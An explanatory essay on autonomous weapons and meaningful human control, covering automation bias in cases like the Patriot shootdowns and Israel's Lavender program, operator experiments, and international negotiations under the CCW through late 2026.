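If a missile flies at 700 metres a second and a ship's gun can hit it from two kilometres away, the gun has less than three seconds to do so, which is too short for an officer to consider each missile. The crew controls the gun by deciding when to switch it on and by knowing what else is flying nearby. This control can still be meaningful, because hardly anything happens in three seconds that would change their reasons for shooting down a missile. But it can fail. During the 1991 Gulf War, an automatic Phalanx gun on the American frigate Jarrett fired at decoy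 foil released by the battleship Missouri, and some of its rounds hit the battleship. A crew that knows about this risk can keep the gun from firing towards friendly ships.

Control over the tank-hunting munition depends mostly on the area and duration of its search. A commander who has just watched enemy tanks enter a wood has good reason to expect that anything tank-shaped there in the next 20 minutes will be one of them. If he extends the search to farmland and lets it run for six hours, he knows much less about what the munition will find, even though its target profile is the same.

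The commander also needs to choose the number of munitions carefully. If he sends 12 into a wood with five tanks, and five of them destroy the tanks, any strike by the other seven will hit a wreck or something mistaken for a tank. He could release them a few at a time and check the results, or program the spares to disable themselves. Neither measure protects a crew who climb out to surrender, so he also needs a way to call off the attack.

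The swarm in the city also has limits on area, time and number, but they achieve much less. Suppose its software is as accurate as the classifier in the earlier town of 1,000 people, where 28% of the flags were correct. If all 50 drones attack the people they flag, about 36 of the attacks will be on civilians. If the swarm has to stop for authorisation after every two attacks, an average of about 1.4 attacks will be on civilians before a person reviews the results. The cap reduces the harm, but 72% of the attacks are still on civilians, and a commander who knew that figure could not lawfully launch the swarm.

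A swarm of drones is harder to switch off than a single drone. If buildings block radio signals, and each of 50 drones has an independent 95% chance of receiving the order to stop, the chance that all of them receive it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. On average, two or three would miss the order and keep operating. Each drone therefore needs to shut itself down after a set time or when it loses contact.

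The army could instead have a person approve every attack. If the drones found 50 targets in ten minutes, one operator would have 12 seconds for each. If a careful check took a minute, the army would need five operators or a slower swarm. Operators with enough time may still miss errors, but they would have a chance to notice that a man with a rifle was a shopkeeper. The swarm would then no longer be an autonomous weapon, since a person would be choosing each target. Meaningful human control may require this for a swarm that hunts people among residents.

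### Whether the phrase is too vague

None of these standards contains a number, so a government could describe whatever its army already does as meaningful or appropriate control. At the preparatory committee, Russia called human control important but said states should decide its specific forms and methods for themselves, an interpretation under which a treaty would not bind any state.

Some lawyers and governments also doubt that control is the right thing to regulate. Australia, for example, sees control and human judgment as a means of complying with humanitarian law, not as a separate obligation. On this view, a weapon that complied with the law under very little human control would be lawful, and close supervision would not make an unlawful strike lawful. That is correct as far as humanitarian law goes. But people who think killing by machine is wrong even when accurate want control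 for its own sake, and they need a rule that goes beyond compliance.

Defenders of the phrase "meaningful human control" can point out that the law of war already uses many vague words, such as "excessive" and "feasible". Ukraine told the experts that leaving control and judgment undefined could be a deliberate strategy, and cited the reasonable commander standard, which later practice has reaffirmed. Panama denied that human control was still vague after more than ten years of discussion. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that Article 36, which had introduced the phrase, called both it and the "context-appropriate" alternative an "overarching shorthand" for the human element. Vagueness in a shorthand is acceptable if the detailed rules behind it are clear.

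Vague standards become clearer mostly when somebody applies them to cases and publishes the reasons. Drivers have a fair idea of what reasonable care means because courts have ruled on thousands of collisions. Courts rarely hear targeting cases, and armies keep most of the evidence secret. "Excessive" has been in Additional Protocol I since 1977, and lawyers still disagree about how many deaths it allows. "Meaningful" would probably become clearer no faster. Ukraine wanted criteria in the text because it feared that some states would exploit the lack of a definition.

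Precise rules have the opposite weakness. A universal limit of 20 minutes would be too long beside a busy road and needlessly short over an empty ocean. A treaty could avoid both problems by requiring commanders to set and record the six limits for every attack, with values that suit the circumstances. If a commander then released a swarm over a town with no time limit, an investigator could establish a violation without first deciding what "meaningful" means.

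## Whether human supervisors catch machine errors

Requiring a person to approve each attack protects civilians only if that person sometimes refuses, and refuses mostly when the machine is wrong. If the operator approves every recommendation, the requirement only delays attacks and provides a person to blame for errors.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when there is reason to question it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where an operator acts on bad advice, from errors of omission, where an operator misses a danger because no alert appeared. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

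Even operators who distrust a machine may miss its mistakes because they have stopped paying attention. According to Freedburg (2017), automated systems from Patriot missiles to Airbus jets have killed people because their operators couldn't switch quickly enough from monitoring the computer to directing it.

### Approving and vetoing

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) draws on John Hawley's more than 35 years of work, much of it as a US Army psychologist, on systems like the Patriot, which the United States developed to shoot down aircraft and missiles. The Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the operator is "in the loop", and the system fires only if he approves. In automatic mode, he is "on the loop", and the system fires unless he stops it. The difference matters most when the operator does nothing, perhaps because he is confused, busy or out of time.

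Suppose software proposes 100 attacks, ten of them wrong, and the operator has time to check only 60. His checks catch 80% of the errors and never reject a real target.

| Rule | Wrong attacks | Attacks on real targets |
|---|---|---|
| He must approve, and unchecked proposals lapse | About 1 | 54 |
| He must approve, and he waves the unchecked ones through | About 5 | 90 |
| He can only veto | About 5 | 90 |

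An approval rule is much safer than a veto if the operator doesn't approve targets he hasn't checked. But the army then loses 36 attacks on real targets, so his commander has a reason to press him to approve unchecked targets. If he does, the result is the same as under a veto, although a person has formally authorised every attack.

### Two aircraft over Iraq

On 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars, flying straight at the battery. The operators sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, probably because its transponder had lost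 power without any warning to the pilot. The operators, who had about a minute to decide, fired.

The crew had followed their rules, and the American investigation found no negligence, as DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported. But their check added little, because the lack of an answer was already one of the criteria the computer used to classify the aircraft as a missile. They couldn't get better information that existed elsewhere, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and nobody had loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The British board also blamed classification criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and training that taught crews to fire early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably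 have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Accounts of the shootdown differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. Two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

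In Hawley's account, nobody at the command centre meant to fire yet. After losing the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before any launch. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. He didn't know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. If Hawley is right, a rule designed to give people more control failed because the officer misunderstood what his order would do. The command centre's error mattered in both versions, but the remedy in Hawley's would have been a clearer display of the system's mode, while in the other it would have been more scepticism about the radar track.

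A general later asked how to keep crews vigilant through what he called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in the war's first 30 days crews had nine Iraqi missiles to engage amid about 41,000 coalition flights.

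Including the two friendly aircraft, there were eleven engagements, and two of them (18%) were mistakes. That is about one mistake per 20,000 coalition flights. An instructor could truthfully cite the rate per flight as a reason to trust the system, but the 18% figure is more relevant to someone about to fire.

### Experiments on following bad advice

Accidents show how supervision fails but not how often. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether its source was described as extensively tested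 or still in testing.

People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer after advice from the algorithm. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. These figures measure influence rather than error, because they include changes from wrong answers to right ones. Participants also had good reason to take advice, since they averaged only 53% correct in practice rounds without a time limit, barely better than guessing.

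Kahn and her colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with an algorithm, including those in which its advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the chance of following wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

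This is encouraging, but it isn't clear that training made the difference. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% correct in practice against the civilians' 52%, and they knew more about AI. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for both, but they had surveyed the civilians three years before the cadets, and people who choose an army career may differ in other ways. They also tested cadets, not officers in combat.

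The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The number of rounds analyzed casts doubt on this conclusion. Each of the 236 cadets completed five easier rounds, and an algorithm gave advice in about four in nine of them, or roughly 524 rounds in total. The analysis contains 516, but it should contain about half as many if it included only rounds in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer, as the paper describes. Many of the "rejections" were therefore probably cadets keeping a first answer that was already right.

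Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust, but in the experiment the description did not affect how often the advice was right. A supplier that exaggerated its testing could exploit the same trust.

Errors may be more common in real operations, for two reasons. Participants always gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas someone reviewing computer-generated targets sees the computer's answer first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, which should make people suspicious. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

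Experts who care about the result may catch more machine errors than people answering a survey. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks suited to their field. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who have a reason to finish quickly. An intelligence officer with a long queue of targets has expert knowledge but may also have a reason to hurry.

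### Twenty seconds for each target

Israel's Lavender program marks people as suspected militants, and an officer then decides whether to authorise a strike. In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* reported that the army relied almost completely on the program in the first weeks of the Gaza war, when it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. One source told the magazine that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man (quoted in Longreads, 2024). They reportedly knew that the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. Before the war, according to Fortune (2024), the army allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

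The article relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence sources, according to The Conversation. The Guardian's report used the same six, so it isn't independent confirmation. The army did not deny that Lavender exists, according to Nover in *Israel's lethal AI*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the army did dispute the account of human involvement, saying that the computer's data was only advisory and that people made the key decisions. Both accounts could be true, since an officer who only confirms the machine's targets is still formally in the loop.

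A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target reviews 180 an hour. If the error rate is 10%, 18 of those targets are wrong. Checking a target's sex can catch a woman misidentified as a male militant, but not a misidentified man. If two of the 18 were women, a reviewer who checked only sex would stop two wrong strikes and approve 16. In 20 seconds he might also compare a name with a photograph, but he could hardly read the intelligence behind the match, find out whether a phone had changed hands, or establish who else was in the house.

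A longer review would have been feasible. Fifty reviewers working eight hours a day could have spent 20 minutes on each of 37,000 people, about 12,300 hours in total, and finished in a month. Urgency may justify a quick decision about a particular man who is about to attack, but it doesn't explain a standard time of 20 seconds for everyone on a list.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders accepted. If commanders had decided to tolerate a 10% error rate, a reviewer who approved nearly everything was following policy and not necessarily showing automation bias. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would then achieve little unless commanders also changed the policy.

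### The strikes on Iran

US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. The system combines image recognition with other data to help staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Bloomberg report from March, write that Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, the American military also continued to use Claude, Anthropic's language model, during the war, despite a dispute in which the company had refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons. Neither account establishes what Claude contributed to any particular strike.

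The number of targets alone doesn't show that nobody checked them properly. If 20 reviewers divided 1,000 targets among themselves and each worked 12 hours, they would have more than 14 minutes for each target. When an American corps used Maven earlier, it needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some of the people no longer needed may have been checking targets, but others were presumably searching for information that the software now finds.

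The public evidence about human review in Gaza and Iran is much weaker than the evidence about the Patriot.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The army trained Patriot crews to trust the system | Published British and American official reports |
| The officer in the F/A-18 case did not mean to fire | Named testimony from Hawley, who studied the shootdowns for the army |
| Officers spent about 20 seconds on a Lavender target | An unnamed source |
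| People made the key targeting decisions in Gaza | A statement by the Israeli army |
| Maven sped up targeting in Iran | Press reporting that Kahn and colleagues cite |
| The US military kept using Claude during the Iran war | An article by Varella, a disarmament campaigner |

None of this shows how long American reviewers spent on each target in Iran, how many recommendations they rejected, or how often the software was wrong. Without those figures, nobody outside the military can tell whether the reviewers' approval changed anything.

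### When somebody stopped the attack

Supervisors have also prevented disasters. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* recounts how a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch just after midnight on 26 September 1983. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real first strike would involve only a handful of missiles, and correctly reported a false alarm. In a smaller case during the Iraq war, a technician from Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, burst into a room shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!", according to an eyewitness quoted by The Register (2004).

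Supervisors are much more likely to catch a machine's error if they have information the machine lacks. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a 1983 missile warning to be false, had a reason for doubt that did not come from the satellites. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had only a symbol and an unanswered signal, both already part of the computer's classification.

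But people can also introduce errors. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, having mistaken them for Houthi missiles. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that a Navy investigation found the captain was wrong to fire, given the information available. The ship's identification system was faulty, the sailors on watch didn't know it, and calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. Kahn and colleagues likewise say that the computer aboard the USS Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner and the crew rejected that identification, although Fleischman blames the ship's tracking software.

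Known cases can't show whether human supervisors usually help, because disasters lead to investigations, while an operator who rejects a bad recommendation may leave no record.

### Missiles that leave no time

An operator may have no time to help against a ballistic missile. Hawley, who opposed using the Patriot's automatic mode against aircraft, accepts that such engagements are too complex and fast for direct human participation. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths.

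The two mistaken shootdowns killed three people. A rule requiring approval for every launch might have saved all three, but more people would have died if the delay had let through a single missile that killed four. This is a realistic worry, since one Iraqi Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in 1991.

The argument doesn't excuse the loss of the Tornado, however. The crew that shot it down had about a minute to decide, and waiting would probably have exposed the mistake. The need to fire quickly at some targets also doesn't justify firing automatically at all of them.

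A compromise that allows automatic fire at missiles but requires approval for aircraft depends on the computer classifying each target correctly. The computer had classified both the Tornado and the F/A-18 as missiles, so neither would have required approval under this rule. The compromise needs a separate check on the classification, such as a second radar or a list of friendly flights, and a crew that knows when that check is unavailable.

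### What has been shown to help

Training probably helps, but the evidence is indirect. The West Point cadets followed bad advice less often than civilians, but no experiment has randomly assigned cadets to receive the training or go without it. The content of the training matters too, since the Patriot crews were fully trained and had learned to trust the system. After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy began 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting software faults, but it has not yet shown how much better its crews now are at catching errors.

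The case for better interfaces is somewhat stronger. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs make people engage critically with a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too hard to follow. For a targeting program, this suggests showing the officer the raw intelligence and asking for his own assessment before revealing the computer's. This is an inference from other kinds of work, and an army would have to test it on targeting.

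Limits on pace have the least direct evidence behind them. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds hid more of the aircraft and also allowed less time, so the effect of time alone is unclear. More time also helps only if there is something more to look at. Another minute would have helped those who fired on the Tornado mainly because the aircraft was about to change course.

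Some remedies don't depend on an operator's alertness. In addition to giving operators more control, the Defense Science Board recommended repairing the identification system and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor in which batteries may not fire would protect a friendly pilot even if the crew believed everything on its screen.

An army could also test how often its own supervisors catch errors. Airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether staff notice them. A targeting headquarters could similarly add invented cases with known errors to its queue, with a safeguard to ensure that none led to a strike. If reviewers caught only two of 20 planted errors, the commander would know that their reviews were stopping few wrong attacks, and could slow the queue or change the check until they caught more.

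## What states have agreed and what they still dispute

No treaty requires an army to have reviewers or to test how often they catch errors. Humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons as it covers every other weapon, but no binding rules deal specifically with them. States have discussed such rules for more than a decade, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a single government can block a decision. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years on a text, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

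### A veto for every party

The CCW has 128 parties. Nearly all of its rules about weapons are in five attached protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays can't detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it.

The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. According to Business Standard's *UN-backed talks consider possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons*, an agreement reached this way is likely to rest on a low common denominator. A state does not need a veto to protect its own freedom, because it can stay out of a protocol it dislikes. Blocking the protocol also prevents other states from adopting it under the CCW. A state may have good reason to do this, since a ban that most countries accept can embarrass an army that ignores it.

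Supporters of consensus usually argue that it keeps the states with the most advanced weapons in the talks. According to the automatic United Nations transcript of the review conference's preparatory committee, Singapore said that a treaty would hardly be effective if those states stayed outside it. Austria, however, warned in 2025 that a poor definition adopted only for the sake of consensus would damage the discussions "for decades or even centuries", as Reaching Critical Will reported. The United States replied that the group could achieve both quality and consensus.

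The first talks, in 2014, were informal. The parties created the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, and in 2019 it agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies in full and that people remain responsible for using these weapons. Human Rights Watch (2022) then argued that the CCW was unlikely to produce a treaty, because its parties lacked a common purpose and deadlines, had to decide by consensus, and did not reliably include everyone. In 2023 the parties gave the experts a more definite mandate, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Digital Watch).

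### What the experts agreed in September

The group met for 30 days over three years. According to Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026), American and Russian opposition still made any agreement doubtful on the last day, 4 September 2026. The group adopted its report that afternoon.

In den Bosch, the chair, later told the preparatory committee what the agreed elements cover:

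1. what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system, which is paragraph 25;
2. the application of humanitarian law, with related prohibitions and regulations;
3. the need for control and human judgment, and how people exercise them;
4. measures to reduce risks at each stage of a weapon's life;
5. responsibility and accountability, which people cannot transfer to a machine.

The report creates no legal duties. It recommends that the review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue.

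The text shrank considerably in its last days. On 3 September the chair removed the former paragraph 34, which dealt with manufacturing among other matters, according to Austria. He explained, according to the United Nations transcript of that session, that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" might make an existing obligation look optional. He therefore left the subject for possible negotiations. Any non-binding text that restates binding law has this problem, and the easiest solution is to cut the disputed passage.

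Switzerland said the same day that the draft was already the minimum, and that further deletions could endanger the whole package. More deletions followed. Besides the cut references to ethics, predictability, reliability and traceability, delegations at the preparatory committee, held the week after the adoption, regretted the loss of:

- legal reviews of weapons after modification;
- human authorisation for material changes to a weapon's mission or targets;
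- a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit.

The last of these is the most serious loss. Brazil and the ICRC, which had both followed the drafting closely, told the committee that the ban had not survived, although Türkiye's late reference to that paragraph had suggested that it had. France nevertheless found clear prohibitions in the report. The most likely explanation is that the final text repeats the general ban on indiscriminate attacks but leaves out the more specific test. The ICRC complained that the report mostly recalls general rules and gives little guidance to the people who develop and use the weapons.

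Austria said the outcome was "quite below our expectations" and blamed a few delegations for bringing fundamental last-minute changes to a text that everyone had worked on for three years. A state that holds out until the final afternoon has a strong position under consensus, because the others must accept its deletions or end without an agreed text. Austria still called the elements a solid basis for negotiations. Germany said after a few nights' rest that it considered them an excellent result. The United States praised the definition and the paragraphs on control and human judgment, and listed the review of modified weapons among the issues that needed more time.

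This left open what the group should do next. The ICRC's delegate repeatedly described the old mandate as finished and concluded that the only sensible step was to write the instrument to which the elements belonged.

### The week in Geneva

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November and stalled before it had an agenda. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, take part in the debate, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, relaying the news agency DPA, reported a narrower demand, that observers speak only at the end. It said no other state supported this demand, but Russia's objection alone was enough to hold up the conference. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism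 of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

States had arrived with very different plans. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a legally binding agreement. Cyprus Mail's *US and Russia resist binding rules on AI weapons* (2026) described several other plans, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explained what campaigners wanted.

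| Whose plan | Task | Legal form | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots | Negotiate a protocol | Binding | One year |
| Chair of the conference | Negotiate a protocol | Binding | Two years |
| United Kingdom, France and Germany | Negotiate an instrument | Left open | Not reported |
| United States | Hold talks towards an agreement | Not binding | Five years |
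| Adopted on 21 November | Develop an instrument | Experts to recommend one in 2028 | Two years |

The talks ran through the final night. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reported that Russia had dragged them out to prevent stricter limits and that the United States did not support binding rules either. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that some delegations refused the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni.

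The change from "negotiate" to "develop" will probably matter more after the meetings than during them, since delegates will argue over the same sentences either way. A government that has agreed only to develop an instrument can say in 2028 that it never agreed to make a treaty. The experts will then have to recommend a legal form, and if they still work by consensus, opponents of a binding protocol can block that recommendation too.

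The mandate's subject may also favour those opponents. According to Anews, the experts are to develop an instrument on applying and implementing humanitarian law in relation to autonomous weapons, alongside other possible measures. A limit on search time is fairly easy to present as a way of applying existing law. A ban on a weapon that an army could use lawfully goes further, so its supporters may have to argue that it is one of the "other possible measures".

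Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. According to Anews, she believed a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from reviewing how states were applying the CCW's existing protocols, which is the main purpose of a review conference.

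### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show how many states support a measure that a single state can block in Geneva. Its First Committee, which includes every member state, votes on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
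| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

UN General Assembly resolution 80/57, from 2025, asked the CCW's parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 resolution called for negotiations, yet support in the committee rose by seven votes. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the abstainers. In 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia had opposed a similar resolution.

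States that vote for negotiations may still decline to sign a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that favour a binding instrument, including some outside the CCW. Its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count halfway through the conference. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the campaign's estimate that only about a dozen states are opposed. The campaign has an interest in high counts, but even its lower count of supporters is a large majority of the CCW's parties.

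That majority has ways around the veto. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to Article 8 of the CCW, under which any party may propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority of the parties agrees (at least 65 of 128), the secretary-general must convene a conference open to all states. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. However, the conference would have to adopt a protocol the way states adopted the CCW in 1980, by consensus, so opponents who attended could claim a veto again.

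Alternatively, states could negotiate through the General Assembly. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, the Assembly adopted it by vote. Russia thinks moving the talks would be counterproductive. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also warned against leaving the CCW, saying that competing forums would deepen the divisions.

### Whether existing law is enough

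Russia told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that humanitarian law already applies in full, and that these weapons can reduce harm. The United States also considers existing law adequate and prefers guidelines. Israel opposes a binding instrument. Türkiye takes a similar position, since it treated the September report as restating existing obligations. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), Lex International, a group that funds policy work, also names India as a leading opponent of negotiations. India itself asked for enough time to keep deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technologies.

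Existing law already prohibits most of what critics fear, such as sending a weapon into a town where it cannot distinguish fighters from civilians. A new treaty would not make that attack more unlawful. But the United States told the committee that the experts need to elaborate how existing rules apply to these weapons. If so, armies can reasonably disagree about what the rules require today. The ICRC and most states conclude that a treaty should settle these disagreements. The United States instead wants states to share their national practices and write guidelines. Guidelines would be quicker to revise than a treaty, but a government could ignore them in a war.

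Some governments want firmer rules without insisting on a treaty. France said the new mandate could be to negotiate, but that it would accept a different one if everyone could agree on it. The United Kingdom asked for a broadly supported mandate that preserved the September consensus. Switzerland and Norway prefer binding rules and would combine them with practical guidelines. Ukraine, which is fighting a war in which both sides use such weapons, supported a protocol or was at least willing to accept one, according to LB.ua.

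China's position is harder to classify. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde calls it a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China welcomed the September report and asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them, and described them so narrowly that the ban would not cover a weapon its operator can switch off. This position lets China support a ban in principle while keeping practically every weapon it might want to build.

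### Weapons that target people

The ICRC proposes a ban on unpredictable weapons and another on autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" (ICRC, August 2026). Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants a similar ban on weapons targeting people, including those that do so in practice even if their makers intended something else.

The ban on targeting people would prohibit the city swarm that hunts anyone carrying a weapon, and also a sentry gun that fires by itself at soldiers crossing a minefield. It would allow the Harpy, ship defences and a munition that hunts tanks, even though hitting a tank will probably kill its crew. The ban is harder to apply to a drone whose target profile is the shape of a motorcycle. Its makers could say that it targets an object, although its obvious purpose is to kill the rider. The ICRC's separate proposal, to limit autonomous weapons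 to targeting objects that are military by nature, would prohibit this drone because a motorcycle isn't one.

Opponents can object that the ban would protect soldiers, who are lawful targets, even in a trench far from any civilian. That is true, and the ban would therefore be new law. Its supporters rely partly on moral objections to killing by machine and partly on the difficulty of recognising surrender and injury, which is as great in a trench with no civilians nearby as in a town. The experts' report contains no such ban. The ICRC wants states to settle the matter in negotiations rather than delay negotiations over it.

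### Whether anyone could verify a ban

Supporters of a treaty often cite the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. It prohibits laser weapons designed specifically to cause permanent blindness, and states agreed on it before any army had used such weapons widely. The protocol provides for no inspections, yet blinding lasers have not become common in war.

Violations of a ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to detect than violations of the ban on blinding lasers. Doctors can recognise the injuries of soldiers blinded by a laser, but a person killed by a drone has the same wounds whether a pilot or a computer chose the target. Wreckage like that in Zaporizhzhia seldom reveals what the crew had told the drone to do.

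States would also be more tempted to cheat on a ban on autonomous weapons than on the ban on blinding lasers. An army loses little by giving up blinding lasers, because it has other ways to stop a soldier, but without autonomous drones it could be unable to use drones at all wherever the enemy jams radio links.

Inspectors can count landmines. In 1997, after consensus in the CCW had produced only restrictions on anti-personnel mines, states negotiated a treaty outside it that banned them. The treaty requires its parties to destroy their stockpiles and report on them every year. Similar inspections would work poorly for software. Suppose a state owns 10,000 drones and 100 of them carry a banned targeting program. Inspectors who examined 300 drones at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100, unless the state had deleted the program beforehand. The state could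 reinstall the program after the inspection, whereas it could not restore a destroyed mine. If the definition of a banned weapon depends on how the crew used it in a particular attack, inspecting it in a warehouse may not show whether the ban was broken.

Some rules would be easier to check than a general ban. If a treaty required every munition to carry a radio receiver or a self-destruct timer, wreckage without either would be evidence of a violation. A treaty could also require records of who approved which target and when. Such records would help an army investigate its own attacks, but few armies would show them to an enemy, and a dishonest army could falsify them.

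Opponents can argue that a ban that cannot be verified would restrain honest states and reward the others. This is a serious objection, but it applies to much of humanitarian law. Nobody can inspect a commander's judgement of proportionality, yet the states that consider existing law sufficient do not propose to abolish the proportionality rule. An unverified ban can still affect the armies whose lawyers take it seriously, the companies that sell to them and the officials who license exports.

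The mine treaty also shows that such restraint can break down. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave because they feared a Russian attack. Inspections would not have prevented these withdrawals, since the governments announced that they wanted mines again.

### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

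Until states agree on a treaty, the most specific limits are those that governments set for themselves. US Directive 3000.09, in its version of January 2023, requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons twice:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree that the design will allow appropriate human judgment, that there are plans for testing, and that a preliminary legal review is complete.
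2. Before the armed forces receive the weapon, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must agree that it has passed its tests, that its operators have training and clear procedures, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need these approvals. Neither do supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, so a new version of the Phalanx would normally be exempt. A new radar-hunting munition would normally need both approvals. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

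The procedure holds named officials accountable for the decision, and it covers development as well as use. But it does not ban any class of weapon, even those that target people. Because it is department policy, a later secretary can rewrite it without consulting any other country.

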